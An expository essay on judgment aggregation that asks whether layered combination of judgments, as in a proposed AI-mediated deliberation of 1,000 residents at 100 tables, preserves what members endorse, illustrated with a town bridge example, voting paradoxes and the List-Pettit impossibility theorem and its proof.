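# Can layered aggregation of many people's judgments preserve what they actually endorse?

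## How judgments are combined, and why anyone would do it in layers

Layered aggregation combines many people's judgments into a single answer in stages. Organisers divide the people into small groups, combine the judgments within each group, then combine the groups' results with each other until one remains. Single-stage aggregation, the more familiar method, combines everybody's judgments at once, as a referendum does. The theory behind both comes from judgment aggregation, a field in which philosophers, economists, lawyers and computer scientists study how a group can form consistent collective judgments from those of its members.

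Layering has attracted new attention because AI systems can now draft statements on a group's behalf. In January 2026, a team based mostly at Google DeepMind described how such a system might serve a thousand people. Earlier experiments had served a handful.

### A thousand residents at a hundred tables

In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) imagine 1,000 residents deliberating over a local issue at 100 virtual tables of ten. At each table an AI mediator, the Habermas Machine, drafts candidate statements of the members' common ground and selects one by predicting how each member would rank them. The tables then form ten clusters of ten. The mediator looks for agreement among the tables in each cluster, and finally among the ten clusters. This produces 100 table statements, ten cluster statements and one final statement, none of which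 combines more than ten inputs. Tessler and colleagues don't specify who would rank or criticise drafts on a table's behalf in the later rounds. They had already published the same passage in August 2025 through the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University.

The design answers an old complaint that deliberation works only in small groups. Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, puts the limit somewhere between a few dozen and a few hundred people. Beyond that, a subset of citizens, usually elected representatives, has to deliberate for everyone else, and most people have no part in the discussions that shape the law. The political scientist James Fishkin describes the same difficulty as a "trilemma" between political equality, broad inclusion and real deliberation. A mass vote provides equality and inclusion without deliberation, while a well-run citizens' assembly provides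 equality and deliberation, but only for the few people who take part.

*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) describes synthesizing thousands of contributions as work that teams of trained facilitators would otherwise do, so Tessler and colleagues seem to go too far when they write that a human mediator could not combine even twenty opinions. But a language model costs much less than such a team, and it can take in a great deal of text. The largest context windows (the amount of text a model can consider at one time) grew about a thousandfold between 2022 and 2025.

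Tessler and colleagues give two reasons for caution about handing the model all 1,000 opinions and asking for one statement. The first is that people would struggle to check the result, because they couldn't easily tell whether the model had invented some of the opinions. AI safety researchers call this a problem of scalable oversight, which is how people can supervise work that is too large or too difficult for them to evaluate directly. The second is that, to win approval from a very large and varied group, a system may produce a short, bland statement that nobody objects to because it has almost no content.

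There is some evidence that one big summary can also underrepresent minority views, which is harder to notice. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers collected 1,000 opinions on each question and asked participants whether theirs was a minority view. Several language models then summarised all 1,000 opinions. On both of the questions in this comparison, every model's summary represented the self-described minority less well than it represented everyone else. This is a reason to distrust a single summary, but it leaves open whether summarising in layers would treat minorities any better.

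Tessler and colleagues favour task decomposition as a remedy, which means breaking a job into pieces small enough for a person to oversee. A member of a table can read ten opinions and the statement drawn from them, and judge whether the statement follows from the opinions. The same goes for ten table statements and the cluster statement above them. They therefore expect the layered process to be more transparent, and perhaps more effective. Their precedent is a 2021 experiment by Wu and others, who summarised entire books with a version of GPT-3 that could take in only about 1,500 words at a time. The experiment shows that the technique can work on long texts, but it is less useful as a guide to combining people's opinions, because a book summary doesn't have to find agreement between chapters or give them equal weight.

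The layered design is a proposal. The experiments with the Habermas Machine used a single layer and groups of up to five, half the size of the proposed tables. Tessler and colleagues call further testing "crucial", and as of November 2026 nobody appears to have published a test of the layered design. They claim only that if the process succeeded, it would have found common ground among 1,000 people. After the first round, the mediator compares the groups' statements, and agreement among those statements amounts to agreement among the residents only if each statement preserves what the people it represents accept.

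### Other ways to reach a thousand people

People can deliberate in small groups and still have their judgments combined in a single stage. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026) describes Deliberative Polling, a method Fishkin developed, in which people talk in groups of 8 to 15 and the organisers do not ask them to reach consensus or convince each other. Afterwards the organisers survey the participants again, individually. No group takes a position, so the final count has only one stage. Large events can have several levels of organisation. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) covers deliberations in which rooms of 5 to 12 people are grouped into "roomgroups", sessions and whole events. One event had 60 rooms on political reform and 56 on climate and the economy. The larger units allow for differences such as when people are available and which language they prefer to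 speak.

Online platforms such as Polis do not use tables. Participants submit short statements and vote on one another's, and software maps the pattern of votes. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, points out that each participant in a large process sees only part of the discussion, mostly the ideas they wrote or responded to. The platform has to supply the overall picture from incomplete data, because nobody has time to vote on every statement. The individual votes do at least remain in the record alongside the software's summary.

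A newer approach uses AI agents to represent people. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had agents interview people and then speak for them in small discussions. This scales because an agent can attend far more discussions than a person can. The 746 participants liked this better than giving their input to a single AI system that wrote the policy alone, but most liked taking part themselves even more. That preference also matters for layered designs, because a resident in the thousand-person scheme contributes an opinion directly only in the bottom layer.

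In the layered scheme, unlike these alternatives, every table produces a result, and that result goes to the next layer in place of the people.

### A town decides about a bridge

To see what such a result contains, it helps to have a smaller case and some exact terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* mentions a city council that must decide whether to build a bridge and must also give its reasons. Suppose a town faces three propositions, a proposition being a statement that a member can accept or reject:

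- *Trade*: the bridge would bring trade to the town.
- *River*: the bridge would leave the river unharmed.
- *Build*: the town should build the bridge.

Suppose also that everyone agrees that the town should build the bridge if, and only if, it would bring trade and leave the river unharmed. The three propositions make up the agenda, the set of propositions that the group must judge. Nobody votes on the link between them, which is a fixed background rule about which judgments fit together. *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) sets out the standard formal model, in which the agenda also contains the negation of every proposition, so rejecting *River* means accepting "not *River*".

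A member's judgment set is the set of propositions on the agenda that the member accepts. It is complete if it answers every question, and consistent if everything in it can be true together. Three yes-or-no questions have eight possible combinations of answers, but the link leaves only four, because someone who accepts *Trade* and *River* has to accept *Build*, and someone who rejects either has to reject *Build*.

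Ten residents at one table might divide like this:

| Number of residents | Trade | River | Build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | accept | accept | accept |
| 3 | accept | reject | reject |
| 1 | reject | accept | reject |
| **Total accepting** | **9** | **7** | **6** |

Each of the ten has a consistent judgment set. To get from ten judgment sets to one, the table needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that takes the members' judgment sets as input and gives a collective judgment set as output. In symbols, a rule *F* turns the list (*J*₁, …, *J*ₙ) into a single set *J*. Under majority rule the group accepts a proposition when more than half of the members accept it, which at a table of ten means at least six. Here all three propositions pass. (At a table of ten a vote can also split five to five, in which case majority rule accepts neither the proposition nor its negation.)

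The output is the table's official position that the bridge would bring trade, that it would leave the river unharmed, and that the town should build it. This is the table's position even though four of the ten residents think the town should not build the bridge.

The result depends on the rule as well as the votes. Suppose the table accepted only what more than two thirds of its members accept. *Trade* and *River* would pass with nine and seven votes, while *Build*, with six, and "not *Build*", with four, would both fail. The table would then officially hold that both conditions for building the bridge are met, but have no position on whether to build it. If the rule were unanimity, the table would have no position on any of the three propositions.

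Each round of combining is a layer. In the town of 1,000, the bottom layer turns residents' judgment sets into 100 official positions, the next turns those into ten, and the top layer turns the ten into one. Single-stage aggregation computes *F*(*J*₁, …, *J*₁₀₀₀). The layered version applies *F* to ten cluster positions, each of which is *F* applied to ten table positions, each of which is *F* applied to ten residents' judgment sets. Layers can use different rules, but using the same rule throughout is the simplest case. The mediator in the DeepMind design works with prose instead of votes, so it fits this description only loosely, but a statement can still be read as a judgment set made up of the propositions it asserts.

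People combined judgments in layers long before they had computers. In some federal votes, each state combines its citizens' ballots into one result, and the states' results decide the outcome. Party branches send delegates to a conference, and committees report to larger committees. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) treats political parties as intermediaries of this kind and says the difficulty is forming one collective position without losing the variety of views behind it.

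### What people want and what they hold to be true

Much of the older theory of voting is about preferences. Residents who rank a bridge, a ferry and a tunnel from best to worst are saying what they want, and the group has to combine their rankings into one. A judgment, by contrast, is a claim that something is true. Someone who accepts *River* makes a claim that a survey of the riverbed could disprove. *Build* is also a judgment, about what the town ought to do, and in this example whether it is correct depends on the other two.

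Combining preferences has its own difficulties, the best known of which was described by the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. Suppose one resident ranks three options, from best to worst, as bridge, ferry, tunnel. A second ranks them ferry, tunnel, bridge, and a third tunnel, bridge, ferry. Two of the three prefer the bridge to the ferry, two prefer the ferry to the tunnel, and two prefer the tunnel to the bridge. The group's preferences therefore form a cycle, even though each resident's ranking is consistent.

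List shows that any problem of combining rankings can be rewritten as a problem of combining judgments. "The bridge is preferable to the ferry" is a proposition that a person can accept or reject, and the requirement that preferences must not run in a circle logically links such propositions. *Judgment Aggregation* (Mongin, 2018) therefore presents the theory as a generalisation of social choice theory, the study of collective decisions that grew out of work like Condorcet's, to judgments of all kinds.

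Going in the other direction is harder. A theory built for choosing among candidates or policies is little help when a group must also state its reasons, and those reasons create the links between its judgments. If the town's official position includes *River* and an engineer later shows that the bridge would damage the river, everyone can see that the case for building no longer holds. If the town had stated only a preference for the bridge, it would have nothing to revise.

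List notes that majority voting carries no risk of inconsistency when the agenda is a single proposition and its negation, or several propositions with no logical connection between them. For example, a town could vote on a bridge and on the colour of the library door, and count the two votes separately without trouble. But when the answers constrain each other, counting each question separately may produce one of the four combinations that no consistent resident could hold.

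The Habermas Machine involves both preferences and judgments. It selects a statement by combining predicted rankings, which express preferences, but the statement itself contains claims and reasons, which are judgments. Even if each of ten tables used an orderly procedure to choose the statement its members like best, the ten statements might still contradict one another about the river.

This raises two separate questions. The first is whether a group of consistent people can always reach a consistent collective judgment. That question would arise even if all 1,000 residents voted at once, without tables. The second is what information the layers lose. A cluster that receives "build the bridge" from a table cannot tell whether six residents accepted it or ten, or, if six did, which of their neighbours' reasons the other four rejected. The final statement could therefore be consistent and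 still differ from what the same rule would have produced from the 1,000 residents directly.

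## What it means for a member to endorse a collective judgment

Six of the ten residents at the bridge table already held every view in its official position. Whether the other four endorse that position depends on what "endorse" means, and it can mean at least five things:

- *Full acceptance*: the member accepts every proposition in the output.
- *Acceptance on balance*: the member agrees with more than half of the output.
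- *Acceptance for the stated reasons*: the member accepts the conclusion, and does so because of the reasons that the output gives.
- *Approval*: the member reads the finished output and says yes to it.
- *Procedural acceptance*: the member thinks the result is wrong, but accepts that it should stand because of how the group reached it.

Anyone who has the ballots can calculate full acceptance and acceptance on balance. Full acceptance requires a resident's judgment set *J*ᵢ to contain all of the official position *J*, and acceptance on balance requires it to contain more than half. At the bridge table, six residents meet both standards, because each of the four dissenters accepts only one of the three propositions.

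Reasons are harder to recover, because a judgment set lists what a person accepts but not why. If the town had not agreed in advance on when it should build, a resident might accept all three propositions but want the bridge mainly because ambulances would reach the hospital sooner. Her ballot would look the same as that of a neighbour who cares about trade. If the trade forecast turned out to be wrong, only the neighbour would stop supporting the bridge.

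Finding out whether people approve of an output requires showing it to them. Tessler and colleagues intend the mediator's statements as proposals for participants to approve or reject. They take the term "common ground" from linguistics, where it means what people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily believing it deeply. In this sense, a resident could approve a statement even if she doubts one of its sentences. She could also accept every sentence in a statement but reject the whole because it leaves out what she cares about most. A ranking of drafts, whether real or predicted, is weaker evidence of endorsement than approval, because she might reject even the draft she ranks highest.

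### Accepting a result one voted against

Procedural acceptance can leave a member with conflicting beliefs, as the British philosopher Richard Wollheim argued in 1962. He imagined a machine that takes in every citizen's choice between policies and returns the most democratic result. A citizen thinks the town ought to adopt policy A and votes for it, but the machine returns policy B. Because she believes in democracy, she also thinks the town ought to adopt whatever the machine returns. She now believes that the town ought to adopt A and that it ought to adopt B, although it can't do both.

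Wollheim considered and rejected two ways to resolve the conflict. The first is that the citizen only ever wanted "A, if most people vote for it". But if everyone's preferences were like that, everyone would want whatever the machine produced, and it would have no opinions about the policies to count. The second is that she accepts B only because it is prudent. That may be true of some people, but others think they have a moral reason to accept a democratic decision, and for them the conflict remains.

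Wollheim himself suggested separating two kinds of principle. On a direct principle, people judge a policy by its own features, such as the harm it does to a river. On an oblique principle, they judge it by a status that people have given it, such as having won a vote. Wollheim held that "A ought to happen" is compatible with "B ought to happen" when the first is asserted on a direct principle and the second is derived from an oblique one, as long as the two principles don't themselves conflict.

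The distinction helps in interpreting a show of support, even if it does not dissolve the paradox. Tessler and colleagues allow for what deliberation theorists call "meta-consensus", in which participants accept an outcome as legitimate because the process was fair, without fully agreeing with its content. Accepting the bridge in this way makes the decision more legitimate, but it is not evidence that the bridge is a good idea. This acceptance also applies only to a particular procedure. A resident who is willing to lose a vote among 1,000 neighbours has not agreed to lose one among ten clusters, which could have a different result.

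### Winning every vote and losing the package

Full acceptance and acceptance on balance can also come apart from majority support, even on questions that have nothing to do with each other. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe pointed this out in *On Frustration of the Majority by Fulfilment of the Majority's Will* (1976), with an example of eleven voters and eleven issues. Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*, use a smaller one, which could describe five residents voting on a bus route, a playground and a swimming pool:

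| Resident | Bus route | Playground | Pool | Results the resident agrees with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | no | 1 of 3 |
| 2 | no | yes | no | 1 of 3 |
| 3 | no | no | yes | 1 of 3 |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes | 3 of 3 |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes | 3 of 3 |
| **Result** | **yes, 3–2** | **yes, 3–2** | **yes, 3–2** | |

A majority approves each project, yet three of the five residents disagree with two of the three results. If residents vote for a package when they agree with most of it, the package of all three projects loses by three votes to two. A package with no bus route, playground or pool wins by the same margin.

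This happens because the agreement is unevenly distributed among the residents. Nine of the fifteen opinions in the table match the results. No other set of results would match more, because taking the majority's side on each issue maximises the total number of matches, regardless of whose opinions they are. Residents 4 and 5 account for six of the nine matches, and the other three residents have one each.

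Ostrogorski's paradox starts from the package instead. It is named after Moise Ostrogorski, who wrote about related problems at the start of the twentieth century. In the version given by Nermuth (1992), in *Two-stage discrete aggregation*, there are five types of voter, each making up 20% of the electorate, and two parties, Red and Black, which disagree on all three issues. Each voter chooses the party they agree with on most issues. Nurmi (1998), in *Voting paradoxes and referenda*, sets out the same opinions under different labels:

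| Voters | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Party chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (20%) | Red | Red | Black | Red |
| B (20%) | Red | Black | Red | Red |
| C (20%) | Black | Red | Red | Red |
| D (20%) | Black | Black | Black | Black |
| E (20%) | Black | Black | Black | Black |
| **Majority** | **Black, 60%** | **Black, 60%** | **Black, 60%** | **Red, 60%** |

Red wins the election with 60% of the vote and carries out its programme. On every issue, 60% of voters wanted the opposite.

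With "Black" in place of "yes" and "Red" in place of "no", these are the opinions of Anscombe's five voters. Counting issue by issue favours Black and counting by package favours Red, so which party has the electorate's endorsement depends on the sense of the word:

| | Red programme | Black programme |
|---|---|---|
| Voters who accept every position in it | 0% | 40% |
| Voters who accept most positions in it | 60% | 40% |
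| Voters who accept any given position in it | 40% | 60% |

Majorities can get their way on every item, and most people can be fairly content, even when nobody accepts the whole of the winning programme. Nurmi describes an election, devised by Brams and others, in which thirteen voters fill three offices from two parties. Party R wins the first office and party D wins the other two, a combination that none of the thirteen voted for. Yet nine of them voted for two of the three winners, so most voters accept the outcome on balance.

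### How much a majority-backed package has to give up

A small change can sometimes produce a package that most members accept. If the town with the five residents drops the pool and keeps the other two projects, residents 1, 2, 4 and 5 each agree with two of the three results, so they accept the package on balance. The number of opinions that match the results falls only from nine to eight.

*The Price of Majority Support* (Fritsch and Wattenhofer, 2022) examines how far a package of decisions may have to depart from the majorities on separate issues to win majority support. In its model, a voter supports a package if they agree with at least half of it. Some package always has majority support, because anyone who doesn't support a package supports its opposite, but that package may not follow the majorities on separate issues. The paper proves that with *t* issues, some majority-supported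 package always follows the majority on at least (*t* + 1)/2 of them, rounded up, such as two issues out of three or five out of nine. No stronger guarantee is possible.

Overriding a majority of 51% loses much less agreement than overriding one of 90%, so a package that sides with the majority on barely more than half the issues may preserve more agreement than that fraction suggests. Fritsch and Wattenhofer therefore also counted how many of people's opinions on individual issues match the package. For three issues, they proved that some majority-supported package always keeps at least five sixths of the matches that the issue-by-issue result would have. If all three majorities are at least two thirds, the issue-by-issue result already has majority support. If the narrowest majority is smaller than that, either the issue-by-issue result or a version with that one decision reversed has majority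 support, and the reversal loses at most a sixth of the matches. The five residents keep eight ninths. Larger groups divided in a similar pattern get closer to five sixths as they grow.

Nobody knows the exact figure when there are many issues. For 999 issues, Fritsch and Wattenhofer calculated that the share a group can always keep is between 69% and 79%. This range describes the worst case, and the two researchers left open how often real groups come near it.

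Under Carl Wagner's "rule of three-fourths", Anscombe's paradox cannot occur if the winning side averages at least three quarters of the voters across the issues. People who oppose a package agree with fewer than half of its results, so if they outnumber its supporters, the average winning side must be smaller than three quarters. Among the five residents, the average is three fifths. A town is most likely to want help with deliberation when opinion is closely divided, and the rule does not exclude the paradox in those cases.

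A good compromise that is known to exist may still be hard to find. *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2023) gives an efficient method for finding a package that meets the guarantee on the number of issues and has at least as many supporters as opponents. It also shows that deciding whether a given group could do better, even by one issue, is NP-hard. This means that an efficient method for deciding it would also solve a large family of other problems that have no known efficient method.

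All of this treats the issues as equally important, which residents rarely do. Baharav and colleagues found that if everyone gives the issues the same weights, there is always a package that doesn't lose a vote against its opposite and agrees with the issue-by-issue result on more than half of the total weight. The guarantee breaks down when people weight the issues differently. Suppose nine residents vote on the pool and the bus route, and everyone wants the bus. Four want the pool and give it 90% of their weight. Five oppose the pool and give it 60% of theirs. Counted by weight, the pool wins by 3.6 to 3.0. But all nine care more about the pool than the bus, so the five opponents will reject any package that includes the pool. A package with majority support therefore has to go against the weighted result on the issue that carries 73% of the group's total weight. Baharav and colleagues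 showed that this figure can get arbitrarily close to 100% with only two different sets of weights.

A more demanding aim is to find a package that loses to no other package in a direct vote. When people share the same weights, only an issue-by-issue majority result can qualify, because a package that sides with a minority on any issue loses to the same package with that issue switched. Checking whether such a result does qualify is hard, since twenty yes-or-no issues produce more than a million packages. Baharav and colleagues proved that deciding whether any package qualifies is co-NP-hard, which again means that no efficient general method is known. They see an advantage in this, since opponents would also struggle to find a package that defeats the official one. The advantage is small for short agendas, because three issues produce only eight packages, which anyone can check by hand.

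These repairs depend on the issues being independent. The town can drop the pool without affecting the bus route, but if it reversed *River* and kept *Trade* and *Build*, it would contradict its own rule about when to build. Majority voting alone can produce such a contradiction, a problem known as the discursive dilemma.

### When the member is a group

In a layered process, the participants above the bottom layer are groups, so "all ten tables endorse the cluster's statement" could refer to the tables' official positions or to the views of the people sitting at them. If all ten tables in a cluster vote as the bridge table did, every table officially accepts *Build*, while 40 of the 100 residents reject it. Official positions can also understate support. Under the rule that required more than two thirds, the same ten tables would have no official position on *Build*, and counting only official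 positions would show no support for a bridge that 60 residents want.

Philosophers have long disagreed about what it means for a group to believe something. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* separates summative accounts, on which a group's belief consists in what its members believe, from non-summative ones, on which it doesn't. List (2014), in *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, argues that "collective attitude" can mean three different things. An aggregate attitude is a summary of members' attitudes, such as a majority count. A common attitude is one that all members hold and know they share. A corporate attitude belongs to the group as an agent in its own right, as when a company intends to enter a market.

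A table's statement could easily be taken as an aggregate of the members' judgments, a view they all share, and the view of the table as an agent in its own right. The mediator produces the statement by aggregation and presents it as common ground, and the next layer treats it as the view of a single participant. Someone has to check whether the members share the statement and whether they have authorised the table to speak for them. A claim about a subgroup is clear only if it gives the number of people and the sense of endorsement, for example "eight of the ten residents at this table approved the cluster's statement after reading it".

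### Which sense to ask for

The right sense of endorsement depends on what the group will use its output for. If the output is a factual finding, as in *River*, acceptance for the stated reasons is the most informative. Acceptance on balance is a poor test, because members of an inquiry might accept nine of its ten findings and reject the one that matters. Procedural acceptance is worse, because a finding that a bridge is safe for the river can win a vote and still be false. If the group has recorded which members relied on which evidence, it also knows whose views should change when a new survey comes in.

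Full acceptance is too strict a standard for a policy package. A town with forty items in its budget may have no resident who agrees with all of them. Acceptance on balance is closer to what people mean by supporting a budget, but calculating it from votes on separate items requires knowing how much each resident cares about each one. Putting the whole package to a vote and counting approvals is safer. The town also needs procedural acceptance from the residents who lose, because they will have to pay for the result and live with it.

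A joint statement that begins "We believe" attributes every sentence to everyone it speaks for, so each of them should accept it in full and approve the finished text. A resident who lost the vote can go along with the decision to build, but it would still be false to say that he believes the river will be unharmed. Sometimes better wording solves the problem. Tessler and colleagues suggest that a statement could report where the group agrees and where it disagrees, which people on both sides could accept in full. In the thousand-person scheme, though, a resident who approved her table's statement has approved only that text. The final statement goes through two more rounds of drafting, and she cannot approve it without reading it.

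## Why no rule always turns consistent members into a consistent group

A committee of three residents advises the town about its bridge. The members vote on *Trade* (*p*), that the bridge would bring trade, on *River* (*q*), that it would leave the river unharmed, and on "*p* and *q*", that it would do both.

| Resident | *p* | *q* | *p* and *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | accept | accept | accept |
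| 2 | accept | reject | reject |
| 3 | reject | accept | reject |
| **Majority** | **accept, 2–1** | **accept, 2–1** | **reject, 2–1** |

Although each resident is consistent, the committee accepts that the bridge would bring trade and that it would leave the river unharmed, but rejects that it would do both. This is the discursive dilemma, in which consistent members' majority votes on linked propositions produce inconsistent group judgments.

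The trouble arises because the majorities for *p* and *q* share only resident 1. Residents 1 and 2 form the majority for *p*, and residents 1 and 3 form the majority for *q*. Any two majorities share at least one member, but the shared members may be a small minority of the group. At the table of ten described earlier, six residents accepted both propositions, so majority voting happened to work.

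According to List, an agenda carries this risk exactly when it contains a set of three or more propositions that cannot all be true together but become compatible if any one of them is removed. Logicians call such a set minimally inconsistent. On the committee's agenda, *p*, *q* and "not both" (the negation of "*p* and *q*") form one.

### From the courtroom to the workplace

Legal theorists came to the problem through courts with several judges. In *Unpacking the Court*, Kornhauser and Sager (1986) concluded that a panel of consistent judges would itself be consistent, in the sense that it would decide the same kind of case the same way each time. A majority of judges with settled views will do this. Kornhauser and Sager were less confident about coherence, which requires a court's decisions to follow from one unified set of principles.

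*Unpacking the Court* gives the example of three judges with different theories of free speech who rule on bans on misleading advertising, leaflets in public places and corporate campaigning before referendums. The first judge would strike down only the campaigning ban, the second all three bans, and the third only the leaflet ban. By majority vote, the panel upholds the advertising ban and strikes down the other two, a combination that none of the judges supports. The paper describes this panel as consistent even though no majority shares a rationale. The court's decisions can stay coherent if the judges agree on what coherence requires and make each new decision fit the earlier ones, but the decisions may then depend on the order in which the cases arrive.

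The contradiction is easier to see in a contract case that *Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) takes from a later article by Kornhauser and Sager. The law requires the court to find a defendant liable if, and only if, the contract was valid and the defendant did what it forbade. One judge accepts both points, one accepts only the first, and one accepts only the second. The defendant wins by two votes to one if the court counts the judges' verdicts, but loses if it takes a vote on each point and then applies the law. Legal scholars call this clash the doctrinal paradox, though List notes that Vacca had published a similar example in 1921, before their debate began.

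The same problem can arise outside the courtroom. In *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2001) imagines workers who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree to do so if the danger is serious and the protection would work. Their opinions divide as the judges' did. The workers will give up the pay rise if the chair takes a show of hands on each reason and derives the decision from those votes, but they will keep it if they hold a secret ballot on the pay rise alone.

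Pettit also describes the reverse case. The workers will install a time clock if it would raise productivity or if it would reassure everyone that the others are doing their share. One worker accepts only the first reason, one accepts only the second, and one accepts neither. Two of the three therefore want the clock, although a majority rejects each reason for it.

He called the problem "discursive" because it can affect any group that bases its judgments on reasons, whether or not a legal doctrine tells the group which reasons count. Mongin identifies another change that mattered more for the theory. In the doctrinal paradox, two methods lead to different verdicts, and the court must choose between them. In Pettit's version, the judgments the group accepts are contradictory when taken together. Nobody has to label some propositions as reasons and another as the conclusion, and the group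 can remove the contradiction by changing any of its judgments. The workers could give up the pay rise against the wishes of the majority, or keep it and overturn the majority's view that the danger is serious.

The contradiction can also build up over time. List and Pettit imagine a political party whose members vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. When they vote in September on whether to cut other spending, their earlier decisions constrain the answer, even if nobody saw the three votes as part of one agenda.

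### The theorem and its proof

Majority rule is only one way of combining judgments, so a natural response is to look for a better one. List and Pettit proved that the search will fail if the rule has to meet four conditions:

- *Any consistent profile allowed*: the rule gives a result for every combination of complete and consistent judgment sets that the members could submit.
- *Complete and consistent output*: for each proposition, the group accepts either the proposition or its negation, and everything the group accepts can be true together.
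- *Anonymity*: only how many people hold each view matters, not who they are or where they sit.
- *The same test for every proposition*: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on which members accept that proposition, and if the same members accept two propositions, the group treats both alike. List and Pettit call this systematicity.

According to the theorem, no aggregation rule meets all four conditions when a group has two or more members and its agenda contains *p*, *q*, "*p* and *q*" and their negations.

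The proof starts from a consequence of the last two conditions. If the number of supporters is all that counts, and it counts in the same way for every proposition, then the group must treat any two propositions with equal support alike. Now take a group with an odd number of members, *n*, and divide their opinions like this:

| Number of members | *p* | *q* | *p* and *q* | Not both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
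| (*n* − 1)/2 | accept | accept | accept | reject |
| 1 | accept | reject | reject | accept |
| 1 | reject | accept | reject | accept |
| (*n* − 3)/2 | reject | reject | reject | accept |
| **Total accepting** | **(*n* + 1)/2** | **(*n* + 1)/2** | **(*n* − 1)/2** | **(*n* + 1)/2** |

The propositions *p*, *q* and "not both" have the same support, so the group must accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept their negations, "not *p*", "not *q*" and "*p* and *q*", which also contradict each other.

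When a group has an even number of members, a tie can prevent it from reaching judgments that are both consistent and complete. Suppose half the members accept *p* and the other half accept "not *p*". The two propositions have equal support, so the group must accept both, which is inconsistent, or neither, which is incomplete. The chair could break the tie with a casting vote, but that would violate anonymity. A standing presumption in favour of "not *p*" would violate the requirement to use the same test for every proposition.

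The odd-numbered case arises in a citizens' assembly of 101 people if 50 members accept both *p* and *q*, 49 accept neither, one accepts only *p*, and one accepts only *q*. Under majority rule, the assembly contradicts itself by accepting *p*, *q* and "not both" with 51 votes each. If it requires two thirds, it has no position on *p*, on *q*, or on whether both are true. Even a perverse rule that accepts whatever a minority accepts leads to a contradiction, because "not *p*", "not *q*" and "*p* and *q*" have 50 supporters each.

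### What the totals leave out

The proof shows that the conditions conflict without making it obvious why. List and Pettit (2004), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, offer an explanation, which they adapted from an argument about preferences by the mathematician Donald Saari. In terms of the bridge, it compares two committees whose members all say that the town should build if, and only if, both *Trade* and *River* are true:

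| | Trade | River | Build |
|---|---|---|---|
| First committee, resident 1 | accept | accept | accept |
| First committee, resident 2 | accept | reject | reject |
| First committee, resident 3 | reject | accept | reject |
| **Total accepting** | **2** | **2** | **1** |
| Second committee, resident 1 | accept | accept | reject |
| Second committee, resident 2 | accept | accept | reject |
| Second committee, resident 3 | reject | reject | accept |
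| **Total accepting** | **2** | **2** | **1** |

The two committees have identical totals, even though everyone on the first is consistent and all three residents on the second break the rule they say they accept. Any method that works only from separate totals has to give both committees the same answer, so it can't make use of the first committee's consistency.

List and Pettit allow two reactions to the paradox. We can keep the conditions and regard the loss of information as the surprising fact behind it, or we can conclude that nobody should expect consistent results from a method that discards the evidence of consistency. The second reaction seems right for a group that has the complete ballots, because it has no reason to ignore how each resident's answers fit together unless doing so protects against something worse.

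### Letting the test vary

The fourth condition is the easiest to challenge. A town might reasonably demand more support for *River* than for *Trade*, because damage to a river may be permanent. Mongin thinks the condition has little in its favour except that many voting rules satisfy it. Later theorems therefore replace it with independence, which requires only that the group's judgment on each proposition depend solely on the members' judgments on that proposition. The town could then use a different threshold for each proposition.

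Independence has a better defence. If the judgment on *River* depends only on opinions about *River*, an organiser cannot change it by adding other questions to the agenda or removing them. (Mongin notes that the protection is incomplete, because the choice of language in which to express the propositions can still affect the result.)

This weaker condition helps with only some agendas, including the original bridge agenda of *Trade*, *River* and *Build*. Suppose the town accepts each proposition if every resident accepts it, and otherwise accepts its negation. Everyone accepts *Build* exactly when everyone accepts both *Trade* and *River*, so the output is always complete and consistent. The rule is independent and anonymous, but it gives every resident a veto. If one resident in a thousand doubts the trade forecast, the town has to accept that the bridge would bring no trade.

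Even this escape fails if the residents also vote on the link, the rule that the town should build if and only if *Trade* and *River* are both true. Suppose one resident accepts *Trade* and the link but rejects *River* and *Build*. A second accepts *Trade* and *River* but rejects *Build* and the link, perhaps because she thinks the bridge costs too much. With vetoes, the town accepts *Trade* and rejects *River*, *Build* and the link. In standard propositional logic, an "if and only if" statement is true whenever its two sides are both false, so rejecting *River* and *Build* commits the town to accepting the link, which contradicts its rejection of the link.

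Adding the link makes the agenda "path-connected", also known as "totally blocked", which means that a chain of inferences leads from every proposition to every other. Each inference may use further propositions on the agenda as assumptions. On the original agenda, a chain runs from *Trade* to "not *River*" (by assuming "not *Build*"), but no chain leads from the negations back to *Trade*, *River* or *Build*, so a rule biased towards rejection could work. Once the link is on the agenda, "not *River*" and "not *Build*" together imply it, and chains can then lead from the negations back to *Trade*, *River* and *Build*.

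Nehring and Puppe proved that on a path-connected agenda, only a dictatorship can always produce complete and consistent judgments from consistent members while satisfying independence, unanimity and monotonicity. Unanimity means that the group accepts whatever every member accepts, and monotonicity means that gaining a supporter never turns a proposition from accepted to rejected. Dokow and Holzman, and separately Dietrich and List, showed that the same result holds without monotonicity if the agenda has a minimally inconsistent set that becomes consistent when two of its propositions are replaced by their negations. The bridge agenda has such a set, because *Trade*, *River*, "not *Build*" and the link cannot all be true, but "not *Trade*", "not *River*", "not *Build*" and the link can.

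List's sketch of the proof shows how one person ends up with all the power. A set of members is "winning" for a proposition if the group accepts the proposition whenever exactly those members do. If one proposition implies another, given assumptions that everybody accepts, a set that wins for the first must also win for the second. On a path-connected agenda, these implications lead from every proposition to every other, so the same sets win for all of them. Under independence, the group therefore ends up applying the same test to every proposition again, even though this was not imposed as a condition.

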